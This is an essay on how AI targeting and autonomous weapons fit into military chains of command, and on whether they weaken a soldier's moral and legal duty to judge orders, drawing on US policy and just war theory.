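# AI in the chain of command and the soldier's duty to judge orders

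## How orders pass down a chain of command, and where AI enters it

A chain of command is the line of authority that runs through an armed force from its highest commander to the person who fires a weapon. Orders travel down it and reports travel up it. Soldiers have a duty to obey orders. Under moral tradition and the law of war, anyone who receives an order also has a duty to weigh it, which means they must judge whether it is legitimate before acting on it and must sometimes refuse.

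Militaries now use artificial intelligence (AI) in the chain of command. Software ranks possible targets for staff officers, and some weapons can attack a target after launch with no further human action. People disagree about whether this weakens the subordinate's duty to judge orders, partly because they are thinking of different machines and partly because "weakens" can mean several things.

### Orders, advice, requests and permissions

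An order is an instruction from someone with authority over the recipient, and it obliges the recipient to act. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to hold a bridge, the sergeant has to hold it, even if the lieutenant gives no reasons. An adviser offers reasons, or a judgement based on them, and leaves the recipient free to do otherwise. A commander who ignores a lawyer's advice may be foolish but has not disobeyed an order. A request gives the recipient some reason to act, because someone wants the thing done, but the recipient may decline. Permission only removes a prohibition, so a pilot with clearance to fire may fire but does not have to.

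In combat, commanders often pass down permission rather than orders. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was close, snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, the machine-gun team confirmed it, and Ramos authorised them to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. But an authorisation leaves the soldier with the rifle more to decide than an order would, because the soldier still chooses whether to fire.

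Even strict orders leave the subordinate something to decide. Most Western armies aspire to "mission command", in which the superior sets the unit's goal and the subordinate works out how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces this style of leadership to the Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and strategist, compared it to a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve the superior's intent in return for wide freedom. Mission command therefore needs subordinates who think, though mostly about how to reach the goal. The duty to weigh orders also requires them to consider whether the goal is one that a soldier may pursue.

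The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass "to accomplish a lawful objective". By this definition, a machine cannot be a link in the chain, but it can assist the people who are or carry out the orders of the last person in it.

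### One strike, link by link

In a hypothetical case, targeting software, which proposes people or objects to attack, has ranked a warehouse on the edge of a town as a probable weapons store. A captain who flies an armed drone from a ground station receives the order to strike it. Armed forces organise such strikes differently, and a planned attack gets more scrutiny than a hurried one, but several people will usually have handled the file on the warehouse before it reaches the captain.

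An intelligence analyst sees the evidence closest to its source, such as satellite pictures, intercepted calls, and records of trucks arriving at a building at night. The analyst can mark the evidence as weak or decline to propose the building as a target. A strike is easiest to stop at this stage because nobody has asked for it yet.

Staff officers then plan a possible strike on a building. They check the building against lists of protected places, choose a weapon and an hour, and estimate how many civilians the blast could reach. They work largely from the analyst's summary, and they can send the file back or recommend against the strike.

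The legal adviser reviews the staff's work and advises the commander on whether the law allows the attack. In US forces, this adviser is a judge advocate, a military lawyer who works inside the command. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that commanders draw on these lawyers' counsel but carry the responsibility themselves. A commander can therefore override a lawyer's objection.

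A proposal becomes an order when the commander approves it. The commander sees the assembled case and its place in the wider operation, but may never have seen the trucks or heard the calls. The commander can refuse, wait, or demand another look.

The captain has coordinates, a line or two of description and live video of a roof and a yard, but can't see most of the reasons for thinking that the building holds weapons. If children walk into the yard, the captain may be the first to know, and can hold fire and report it. The law of war requires attackers to call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The captain can also refuse the order outright, at some personal risk, and the law has a test for when a soldier must refuse.

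So the person who fires has the best view of what is at the warehouse now, but the people who best understand why it is on the list are far away. Elsewhere the chain is shorter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one small piloted drone in the war between Russia and Ukraine: a pilot for each drone involved, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. The count includes no lawyer, though it also seems to leave out whoever found the target.

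### Three places for a machine

AI can give advice before any order exists. A decision support system gathers information, ranks options or makes recommendations, while a human formally decides. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence* describes these uses with Boyd's model of decision-making, a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Programs filter sensor data to help people observe, point out correlations and risks to help them orient themselves, and run simulations to help them choose between plans.

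How far such advice intrudes on human judgement depends on the question the program answers. In remarks published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a former operator of the US Navy's Tomahawk missile and Aegis missile-defence system compares two designs. One program returns a yes or no on whether a target meets the legal tests for attack, which the former operator finds highly problematic. The other helps a soldier find the evidence that bears on those tests, and may speed up the search without shortening the time a person spends thinking about the results.

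Software can also supply the content of the order. A commander decides to hit weapons stores this week, and a ranked list determines which buildings those are. The warehouse was chosen this way. Lyngaas reports that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System can already identify potential targets and move them into a workflow for military leaders to consider. Formally, the software has only advised the commander, who could have said no. But the captain at the ground station receives an order with the commander's full authority behind it, and the score, the alternative explanations and any doubts may not have been passed on.

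Finally, machines can carry out the order. An autonomous function is a task, such as selecting or engaging a target, that a machine performs without further human action. Many drones in the war in Ukraine steer themselves for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A human may have picked the target in those cases, whereas a drone sent over a district to find and destroy weapons stores would pick its own. CSIS says that nobody has yet fielded a drone with full autonomy from planning to strike, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Elsewhere in the same paper, it describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so even specialists evidently find it hard to say which systems count. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, wrote in April that there was no public knowledge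 of the Pentagon using a large general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, inside an autonomous weapon.

### In, on and off the loop

Military writers classify these arrangements by how much control a person has over a strike. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot strike until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it strikes unless a person stops it. With the human off the loop, nobody can intervene between activation and impact.

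A captain who moves from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop" can no longer refuse by doing nothing, and instead has to notice the problem and intervene before the weapon arrives.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on an unpublished revision of US targeting doctrine from April 2026. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also raises the possibility that the speed of war will require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the reply can be consistent with the chapter's account of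 the future.

A person in the loop has little control over a decision if they have only four seconds and a green light to go on. This is why people call for meaningful human control, which means that humans should have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to answer for it. The speaker at CSET rejects the idea that a human in the system is automatically a failsafe. Having someone to blame is accountability only in a thin sense. Real control requires training, certification, regular exercises, engineers who work alongside units, and oversight that matches the gravity of the decision. The speaker argues that a state that will not pay for these has in effect handed the decision to the machine, whatever its written policy.

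Ramos's firefight is a fair illustration, although it involved no AI. He had air support, radios and elite soldiers, and every source agreed, yet the decision was wrong. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped. He still wants humans to keep the lethal decision in close combat, because he believes reading intent on a chaotic street takes judgement that more data will not supply. One incident in 2009 cannot settle that prediction about machines, but it does count against assuming that a human who approves a strike has checked it.

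No treaty requires meaningful human control. States do not share a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to a March primer from the Congressional Research Service (2026). Mother Jones reports that a conference of more than 120 countries in Geneva ended in November 2026 with two more years of talks planned, which may produce only optional rules. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the forum works by consensus, and the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed.

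### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is a Department of Defense policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but its glossary does not define "appropriate".

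The definitions are more exact, and they turn on who selects the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track them, prioritise them or guide itself to them.
- An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon belongs to the autonomous class but lets an operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

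A general class of target, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific group. A drone is semi-autonomous if the captain sends it to a specific warehouse, even if its flight system is sophisticated, but autonomous if the captain sends it to destroy whatever weapons stores it finds in the district.

The difference determines how much review a weapon gets. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and so are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive bans no particular weapon, as a comment in Breaking Defense on its 2023 release pointed out. It also does not require a human in the loop, since weapons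 that operate without one can be approved. This is hard to reconcile with a Pentagon official's statement to Lyngaas that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator has always been in the loop.

The directive covers only weapons, so on a plain reading it leaves out a stand-alone program that ranks warehouses for a commander. CSIS wants to close this gap by counting software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets through the munitions it commands. That definition would still miss the ranking program in the invented case, because a commander and a captain both have to act. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms because people routinely confuse them.

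NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and called for yearly reviews after that. A week later Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defense secretary with concerns about any revision that would speed up fielding, reduce testing or limit the human judgement of commanders and operators. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which the new command is to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027.

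Practice may also lag behind policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey in which Congress's auditors questioned officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but the uncertainty about monitoring is still not reassuring, because the directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review can be fielded.

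### Four things "weakening the duty" could mean

Suppose someone claims that the software has weakened the captain's duty to weigh the order. The claim could be any of these:

1. The duty ceases to bind, or it narrows. The captain no longer has to ask whether the warehouse holds weapons, because others have taken over that question, and perhaps need only watch for civilians in the yard.
2. The duty still binds, but the captain has an excuse for breaching it. The captain should have queried the order and did not, yet deserves little or no blame, say because the rankings had always proved right before.
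3. The captain cannot fulfil the duty. The order comes with ninety seconds to act and no access to the evidence.
4. The captain is less inclined to fulfil it. There is time, the file is open and an objection would get a hearing, but the captain trusts the ranking, or feels that the decision belongs to somebody else.

Experiments can help determine whether soldiers are able to check a machine's output and whether they bother to. Deciding whether a duty has narrowed, or whether an excuse is good enough, also requires moral and legal argument.

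If officers grow less inclined to question a ranked list, that does not change whether they ought to. Being unable to judge an order is a better excuse, since many philosophers hold that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Even so, it may do little to excuse the captain. Someone who cannot judge the evidence in ninety seconds can perhaps ask for more time, or decline to fire until the file arrives. As the speaker at CSET points out, armed forces have yet to choose what to do with the time AI saves them, so the captain's inability may turn out to result from another person's decision.

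## The duty to weigh an order against the common good

A captain ordered to strike a warehouse needs a standard for judging whether the order is legitimate. The oldest one in Western moral thought is the common good, the shared good of a political community, which authority exists to serve. Commanders may give orders because a community needs people to direct its defence, so an order that works against that purpose loses at least part of its claim on the subordinate. It is less clear how much the subordinate must do to check an order against this standard. Theologians disagreed about that for centuries before targeting software existed, and some of their reasons apply directly to its use.

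### What counts as the common good

The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of Catholic bishops held from 1962 to 1965, defined the common good as the social conditions that allow people, in groups or individually, to reach their fulfilment more easily. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 letter on artificial intelligence, Pope Leo XIV starts from that definition but thinks a list of conditions leaves something out. He writes that the common good belongs to everyone and that people can only achieve and protect it together. Peace in a town is an example, since nobody can own a private share of it.

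Medieval writers on the common good mostly had a single city or kingdom in mind. Leo also writes of a global common good, and calls any plan to eliminate or subjugate a nation gravely immoral. So the families living around the warehouse count in the captain's judgement, even if they are citizens of the enemy state.

Soldiers can easily mistake victory for the common good. Reichberg (2010), in *Thomas Aquinas on Military Prudence*, points out that Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, classed generalship as a form of prudence, or practical wisdom, rather than as an art or a science. Prudence requires a good purpose, whereas a skilled archer can shoot well for a bad one. On Aquinas's account, a general therefore fails as a general if he wins the war by wrecking the community it was meant to protect.

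Rulers may confuse the common good with the state's interest or their own. The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria rejected both ideas of the common good. In *The Second Relectio*, a lecture on the law of war, he argued that neither expanding an empire nor winning glory for the prince is a just cause for war, because a prince must subordinate both war and peace to the common good. Elsewhere he held that a war that benefits one state is still unjust if it does great harm to the rest of the world.

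The common good also differs from the greatest total benefit. Someone who only added up benefits could approve of deliberately killing one family to spare two others. Vitoria allows some incidental killing of innocent people in war but never intentional killing. In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas says that a law that spreads its burdens unequally is unjust even if the lawgiver was aiming at the common good. But he was not an individualist, and in the same passage he compares the citizen to a part that nature will harm to save the whole.

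Legality is not enough either, because Aquinas thinks that law itself has to serve the common good. He imagines a besieged city where the law requires the gates to stay shut, but the enemy is chasing some of the city's defenders towards the walls. He says the guards should open the gates, because the lawgiver wanted to protect the city and had not foreseen this case. A subordinate can therefore do the wrong thing by obeying the letter of a valid rule.

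### The soldier under an unjust king

The classic passage on the soldier's obedience is in Augustine's *Contra Faustum Manichaeum*, a polemic from around the year 400. While defending wars fought at God's command, Augustine wrote that a just man may fight even for an ungodly king, if he is certain that the order does not break God's law or is uncertain whether it does. A soldier who is certain that the order breaks God's law has no excuse. Even for the uncertain case, Augustine writes only that the king is "perhaps" guilty while the soldier is innocent. In a common English translation, the soldier is innocent "because his position makes obedience a duty", which sounds like a broader excuse than the Latin gives.

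The qualification was sometimes dropped. DeCosse's *Archbishop Broglio's Comments on Conscience Exemplify Catholic Morality* quotes a soldier in Shakespeare's *Henry V* who believes that if the king's cause is wrong, obedience to the king "wipes the crime of it out of us."

Augustine's rule still requires very little of the captain at the ground station. It excuses a soldier who obeys despite doubt, and Augustine does not tell the soldier to try to resolve that doubt. A captain with coordinates and a line of description will nearly always be in doubt, so the rule would excuse almost any strike. The less the captain knows, the more the rule excuses, which is a bad incentive to build into an army.

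Aquinas asks for more. *The Natural Law Theory of St. Thomas Aquinas* starts from his definition of law as an ordinance of reason for the common good, made by whoever has care of the community, and promulgated. He adds in the *Treatise on Law* that a sovereign's will has the force of law only if it follows reason. A law can then fail in its end, its author or its form, and so can a military order. A commander might order the strike on the warehouse to impress a visiting minister (a bad end), might lack the authority to approve strikes in that district (the wrong author), or might follow a plan that always puts the risk on the same despised minority (an unfair form).

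Laws that fail in these ways do not bind in conscience, except perhaps to avoid scandal or disturbance. In New Advent's *Question 104. Obedience*, Aquinas likewise says that subjects need not obey a ruler who commands what is unjust, except perhaps to avoid scandal or danger. In an army this exception could apply to many orders, since any refusal may endanger somebody. Aquinas also only permits disobedience to unjust commands, whereas he requires it when a command is against God's law. He calls obedience in unlawful matters "indiscreet".

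He also limits what a superior may command. A higher authority overrides a lower one, as an emperor overrides a proconsul, and each superior has authority only within a certain sphere. A soldier must obey the general in matters of war, but not, for example, about whether to marry.

In New Advent's *Question 50. The subjective parts of prudence*, Aquinas explains why obedience needs judgement. Inanimate things move only when something else moves them, so whether they go right depends entirely on the mover. People under command move themselves by their own free will, so they need their own prudence to direct them towards the common good as they obey. Aquinas compares the ruler's prudence to a master craftsman's and the subject's to a manual worker's. Both think about the same job, but the ruler sees it more generally.

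An autonomous weapon is inanimate and has no prudence, so the people who build and launch it must supply all the judgement that a human subordinate would have contributed while carrying out the order. A captain who fires on every building in a list of proposed targets has given up the prudence that, for Aquinas, separates a soldier from a weapon.

Aquinas requires prudence of everyone who obeys, so the private, who is still a subject, cannot just be brave and leave the thinking to the general. This holds even though Aquinas describes a separate *military* prudence and associates it chiefly with the commander-in-chief. He says that carrying out military service is a matter of courage and directing it is a matter of prudence.

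### Vitoria's division of labour

In his lecture on the law of war, Vitoria worked out who has to examine what. The Cambridge edition, *On the Law of War* (2012), dates the lecture to 19 June 1539 and describes it as a continuation of an earlier one on the American Indians. Spain was conquering them at the time, so whether soldiers could trust their king was a practical question.

Vitoria argues that anyone of any rank who is convinced that a war is unjust must not fight in it, even if the prince commands it and even if the conviction is mistaken. His reason is that nobody can authorise the killing of innocent people, and in an unjust war the enemy is innocent.

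For Vitoria, the duty to investigate a war's causes depends on a person's position. Senators, lesser rulers and anyone else on the prince's council must examine them, because they may be able to prevent the war, and a person who can save a neighbour from death must try. If they neglect the inquiry and an unjust war follows, they share the guilt. Vitoria also doubts that a king can examine such a question alone. He wants the king to seek the judgement of many wise and upright people and to hear those who oppose the war.

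Vitoria says that ordinary subjects may presume a war is just, because a state cannot explain all its acts to everyone and ordinary people could not stop the war even if they saw that it was wrong. They may take the proper authorities' deliberation as proof enough, unless it is quite certain that the war is unjust.

But sometimes the signs of injustice are so strong that ignorance excuses nobody. Vitoria's examples include the soldiers who crucified Christ on Pilate's orders. Theologians call ignorance invincible if the person could not have overcome it, and only that kind excuses completely. Negligent ignorance is a failure to know what one could and should have found out. With soldiers, Vitoria worries mainly about something closer to wilful blindness, because he suspects that some deliberately avoid finding out. He discusses negligence in the case of rulers, arguing that a ruler who doubts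 his title to a territory and does not investigate no longer holds it in good faith.

Vitoria follows Augustine in holding that soldiers who merely doubt whether a war is just may fight in it. Adrian of Utrecht, later Pope Adrian VI, had taught that they may not, because they risk taking part in a grave sin. Vitoria replies that a soldier can doubt whether the war is just without doubting whether to serve, just as a court officer can doubt a verdict and still be sure he must carry it out. If soldiers stayed at home whenever they had doubts, they might betray their country to its enemies, which he considers much worse than fighting in doubt. The comparison with the court officer holds as long as the verdict followed a proper hearing.

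### Who sits on the council now

Vitoria was discussing whole wars, and his reasons for excusing ordinary soldiers look weaker when applied to the captain's order for a single strike. A captain who holds fire stops the strike, at least for the moment, whereas a soldier who stays at home cannot stop a war. A government cannot explain its whole foreign policy to every recruit, but the staff could attach the evidence about one building to the order to strike it, if secrecy and time allow. The captain can also rely on the authorities' deliberation only if it took place, and there was very little of it if the commander approved forty buildings from a ranked list in an hour.

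The analyst, the staff officers and the legal adviser are clearly counsellors in Vitoria's sense, since the commander hears from them before deciding. The engineer who built the ranking program is a harder case. Suppose this engineer decided how much night-time truck traffic should count as a sign of a weapons store, finished the job three years ago and has never met the commander. The engineer has no place on the council, but Vitoria gave counsellors this duty because they can prevent a wrong, and a different setting might have kept the warehouse off the list. Hardly anyone further down the chain would know the setting existed. If the ability to prevent a wrong matters more than a place on the council, the engineer is a counsellor too.

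Leo comes close to saying so. He wants armed forces to hold to account those who "design, train, authorize and employ" the technology. He also describes what amounts to negligent ignorance in a modern workplace when he warns that researchers, investors and others in the field who look only at their own sector may persuade themselves that their work is morally neutral, and so cooperate, perhaps unknowingly, with projects that feed violence.

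Engineers cannot examine every strike, but they can find out how often the program mistakes a grain store for an arms dump, and they can ask how the customer intends to use the program. They are negligent if they never ask, but not if the customer deceived them.

Some people would rather hold one person responsible. Kuennen (2023), in *Developing Leaders of Character for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, describes a workshop in El Paso where cadets, students, philosophers and US Air Force personnel discussed a case in which a target identification tool had contributed to avoidable civilian deaths. They spent half an hour debating whether to blame the analyst, the developers, the senior leaders who adopted the tool or the operator who acted on its output. Then a young officer said, as if it were obvious, that the commander was responsible. Kuennen largely agrees, partly because AI can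 spread responsibility across so many people that somebody has to assume it. This is a sensible way to decide who answers for a strike afterwards, but it does not settle who should have examined the target list beforehand. Vitoria held that a king's guilt never cleared his counsellors.

Software can also reduce the number of people who advise a commander. If a program does the work of twenty analysts, the commander may get more advice than before, but fewer people will have had the chance to object to it.

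### From the king's subject to the soldier's conscience

DeCosse, who directs Catholic ethics at a centre in California, argues that the Second Vatican Council moved responsibility for judging a war towards the soldier's conscience. The bishops were thinking of the Second World War and of a Catholic habit of obedience that had left many believers open to fascism. In *Gaudium et Spes*, the Council's document on the modern world, they asked for humane legal provision for conscientious objectors.

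In 2007 Pope Benedict XVI beatified Franz Jägerstätter, an Austrian farmer whom the Nazis had executed in 1943 for refusing to serve. Jägerstätter objected to this war, though not to all wars, and denied that Hitler alone was responsible for it. Vitoria would have had to agree that a man with that conviction must not fight. Since Vitoria's time, the Church has mainly changed what it expects of people who have not yet formed such a conviction. Vitoria let them rely on their superiors' judgment, whereas the Council gave them more reason to examine the question themselves.

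Timothy Broglio, the Catholic archbishop for the US armed forces, applied this teaching twice within two months. In December 2025, after American attacks on boats suspected of smuggling drugs, he said that it would be illegal and immoral to order the deliberate killing of survivors who posed no immediate lethal threat. On 18 January 2026, when the BBC asked about a possible order to attack Greenland, he said that "within the realm of their own conscience" it would be morally acceptable for soldiers to disobey. Vitoria would have gone further and required anyone convinced that the attack was unjust to refuse. DeCosse welcomes both statements but concedes that a country under attack may have claims, based on the common good, that weaken appeals to individual conscience.

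Leo takes up weapons directly in paragraphs 197 to 200 of his letter. He says that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems, because moral judgement involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He then gives criteria for judging military AI:

- Responsibility has to stay with identifiable people, whose part in the decision others can verify.
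- People need time for moral judgement, so speed must not be the overriding aim when a decision is irreversible.
- Those who choose targets must distinguish combatants from civilians and consider what an attack will do to defenceless people.

These paragraphs describe what a subordinate would need in order to weigh an order, though they don't discuss refusing one. A captain with ninety seconds and no file lacks the time that Leo asks for, even if the commander's name is on the order. The US bishops' conference's summary, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026), covers accountability and human control but leaves out the criterion about time, which armies will probably find the hardest to meet.

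Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, supports the Pope's requirements in an interview with katolsk.no (2026). He warns that AI systems can undermine their users' critical judgement, so users need training and must understand the systems' limits. But he does not think control requires continuous human intervention, and he points out that AI can help identify and protect civilians as well as target combatants.

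### Is just war theory outdated?

The letter also caused an argument because Leo calls just war theory "now outdated" in paragraph 192 and complains that people have too often used it to excuse wars of every sort. Soldiers in this tradition have judged wars by the theory's criteria, such as just cause, last resort and the immunity of civilians. If the Church has dropped these criteria, it is unclear what a Catholic soldier should use instead.

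A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Spurning just war, Pope Leo ends Catholic 'permission slip' for conflicts*, called the sentence a repudiation. Reichberg thinks Leo rejected only the nineteenth-century idea that a state may choose war to settle a dispute or enforce its rights. Winright (2026), in *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, notes that Leo uses several of the traditional criteria. Leo insists on last resort when he discusses autonomous weapons, and on distinguishing combatants from civilians when he discusses targets. He also begins the sentence by reserving the right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". Reichberg's narrower reading fits the letter better.

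The Pope's later remarks are less clear. According to *"No Just War" in Iran*, from the newsletter Letters from Leo, a reporter on his June flight to Madrid translated him as saying that the notion of a just war no longer applies, while the Vatican's English version limited the remark to Iran. In August he praised military service, as The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo defends military service as a 'noble mission'* reports. The Church is now reviewing the doctrine, according to The Week's *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?*, and critics such as the philosopher John Rist insist that fighting is sometimes necessary and therefore just.

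All of these positions leave soldiers with at least as much to consider. If fewer wars are justified than governments claim, it is harder for soldiers to rely on Vitoria's presumption in favour of the prince. The commander of NATO's Joint Warfare Centre similarly concluded in The Catholic Herald's *Nato commander backs Pope Leo XIV's rejection of 'just war'* that soldiers must be prepared to reflect on the moral consequences of using force.

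### An oath to a constitution

Soldiers who do not share the theology can derive a similar duty from their oath. American officers swear to support and defend the Constitution, so their first loyalty is to a legal and political system, and the president has authority over them only within it. An officer can apply Aquinas's test of the author by asking whether the person giving an order had the constitutional power to give it, which requires no theory of human fulfilment.

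Kuennen bases the duty on the officer's professional role. He argues that officers are "stewards of the common good and public trust" because they exercise military power on behalf of the state, and that they must defend their society in a way compatible with its values.

A constitution is easier to consult than the common good, but it covers less. A government can follow every constitutional procedure and still start an unjust war, and the people living near the warehouse have no part in the American constitution. An officer who cares about them needs another standard, such as human rights or the law of war.

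### Huntington's objection

The main objection to this duty is that subordinates are not qualified to judge the common good. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington made the best-known modern version of this objection in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He argued that officers are experts in the use of force, but that civilian leaders should choose political ends and professional officers should obey them. He thought officers keep their consciences, but he expected conscience to justify disobedience only rarely.

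The objection makes one claim about the captain's knowledge and another about the captain's standing. A captain cannot tell whether destroying weapons stores this week will shorten the war or ruin a secret negotiation, and Vitoria and Aquinas would both accept that. But the captain can notice that an order plainly harms the community without working out what would be best for it. From the ground station, the captain can see children in the yard, whatever is happening in the negotiations. The objection also assumes that superiors know more. They usually do know more about the wider war, but a commander who approved the warehouse because of its place on a ranked list may know no more about the building than the captain does.

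The claim about standing is more serious. Citizens can vote out a government but not a general, and an army that obeyed only when it agreed with the policy would have a veto over elected leaders. This danger grows with rank. A captain who refuses one strike hardly threatens civilian control, but a group of senior generals who refuse a war might bring down the government. Yet Vitoria puts the heaviest duty to examine the cause of a war on those near the top. The two views can be partly reconciled, because Vitoria's counsellors investigate, object and advise before the prince decides, without taking the decision away from him. Refusal comes later, and only for those convinced that the cause is unjust.

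After the story of the city gates, Aquinas adds a rule for subordinates, that it is not for everyone to decide what is useful to the state. Anyone in doubt should follow the letter of the law or consult those in authority, unless the danger is so sudden that there is no time to ask. By that rule, the captain should not call off the strike because of a private theory about the campaign, but should hold fire when children appear, and then report it.

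Huntington's account of the profession also allows officers to weigh an order against the common good. As Kuennen notes, he compared officers to doctors and lawyers, experts who perform a service that society needs. Doctors are expected to refuse a treatment that would plainly harm the patient, even though they do not set health policy.

The objection is weakest when applied to the analyst. An analyst who thinks the evidence about the warehouse is weak knows more about that evidence than the general does, and can decline to propose the building as a target without disobeying an order, because no one has given one yet.

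## What gives an order authority, and whether a machine's recommendation has any

Unlike the analyst, the captain has received an order. The order gives the captain a new reason to strike, even if the captain would otherwise have decided against it. Philosophers disagree about where that reason comes from and how much killing it can justify. If a commander passes on a program's ranking as an order, some of what normally gives orders their authority may be missing.

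### Why an order is more than one more reason

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their own will to another person's. His best-known example comes from an earlier book, *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), in which an officer orders a soldier called Jeremy to commandeer a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy good reasons not to. Jeremy admits that the friend may be right, but thinks it makes no difference, because a subordinate's job is not to decide what would be best. He would refuse an order to commit an atrocity, but thinks this one is ordinary.

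Raz thinks that an order is a pre-emptive, or "exclusionary", reason, one that replaces a person's own weighing of the case instead of being added to it. Himma's *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right to Tell Me What to Do* quotes Raz as writing that the authority's decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". The officer is supposed to have considered the tradesman's livelihood and the army's need for transport already, so Jeremy would count them twice if he weighed them again alongside the order.

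Under Raz's normal justification thesis, a soldier should defer to an officer if he is more likely to do what he has reason to do by following the officer's orders than by following his own judgement. Getting the answer right must also matter more than deciding for oneself, so an officer cannot order a soldier to marry, even if the officer is better at choosing a spouse for him. Finally, as Placani (2021) explains in a critique of Raz, subordinates must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate.

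Renzo (2018), in *Political Authority and Unjust Wars*, thinks Raz's account leaves subordinates too little room for judgment. In his example, a doctor trying to save a patient orders a nurse to give the patient a pill, but the nurse has strong evidence that the pill will kill him. Renzo says that Raz's account commits the nurse to handing it over. That is a little unfair, since Raz allows that some mistakes disqualify an order, but it is hard to see how the nurse could spot such a mistake without weighing the case. Renzo proposes that orders create only a presumption against weighing the case, which lapses once the subordinate has good grounds for believing that the order is mistaken and is sufficiently confident that it is.

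Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, goes further, arguing that deliberation never needs Raz's exclusionary reasons. If so, the captain should perhaps have been weighing every order all along, and orders based on software need no special argument. Most participants in the debate about obedience assume that an order is more than one consideration to be weighed.

### Expertise and command

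The title of Himma's earlier article is a fair objection to Raz's test. If authority depends on doing better than the subordinate would, a good enough expert seems to gain a right to give orders. But a weather forecaster who is always right about snow cannot order a pilot to stay on the ground. The forecast gives the pilot a reason to believe it will snow, and the pilot or a superior decides what to do about it. An order gives its recipient a reason to act. An expert's opinion also loses its force once the listener learns that it is wrong, but a wrong order can sometimes still bind.

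Armies and hospitals need both kinds of authority. As Renzo points out, if nurses took doctors' instructions as advice, the instructions would only be evidence of what was good for the patient, and few people would want to be treated in that hospital.

A program that ranks buildings has at most the authority of an expert. It holds no office and cannot be held accountable for a decision. Renzo (2025), in *Fighting Unjust Wars*, discusses the philosopher Victor Tadros's related argument that people can coordinate by agreeing to follow whatever arrangement a machine picks at random, even though the machine has no authority and issues no orders. Tadros concludes that coordination does not require binding orders. Renzo replies that the prior agreement has already solved the coordination problem. On both views, any obligation to follow the arrangement the machine picks comes from people. Similarly,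 drivers have to stop at a red light because lawmakers said so.

The captain therefore has no duty to obey the ranking. It is harder to say how much authority the ranking gains when a commander turns it into an order.

### The jailer who knows the verdict is wrong

Raz's test is whether the subordinate does better by deferring. In his 2007 article *On Following Orders in an Unjust War*, Estlund looks instead at the procedure that produced the order. He imagines a jailer who has watched a fair trial on television and can see that the jury has convicted an innocent man. The jailer could let the prisoner escape without anyone knowing it was deliberate. Estlund thinks the jailer should keep him locked up, because it is not the jailer's place to substitute his own verdict for the court's. For readers who disagree, Estlund offers a second case, in which the prisoner did embezzle $1,000 but the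 court has given him twenty years when anything over five is indefensible. He expects most people to agree that the jailer may hold the prisoner for all twenty.

Estlund then extends the argument to an executioner, and from there to a soldier whose country has gone to war by mistake. The soldier must obey if the mistake was honest, meaning that the decision came from a legitimate procedure that was a fair and competent attempt to inflict harm only when it was just. If citizens instead voted on whom to imprison according to whom they disliked, everyone would have an equal vote, but the jailer could no longer say that somebody else had dealt with the question of guilt, because, as Estlund writes, it is "not being looked after anywhere". He thinks that for decisions to go to war, the counterpart of a jury trial is a democracy with open debate and real dissent.

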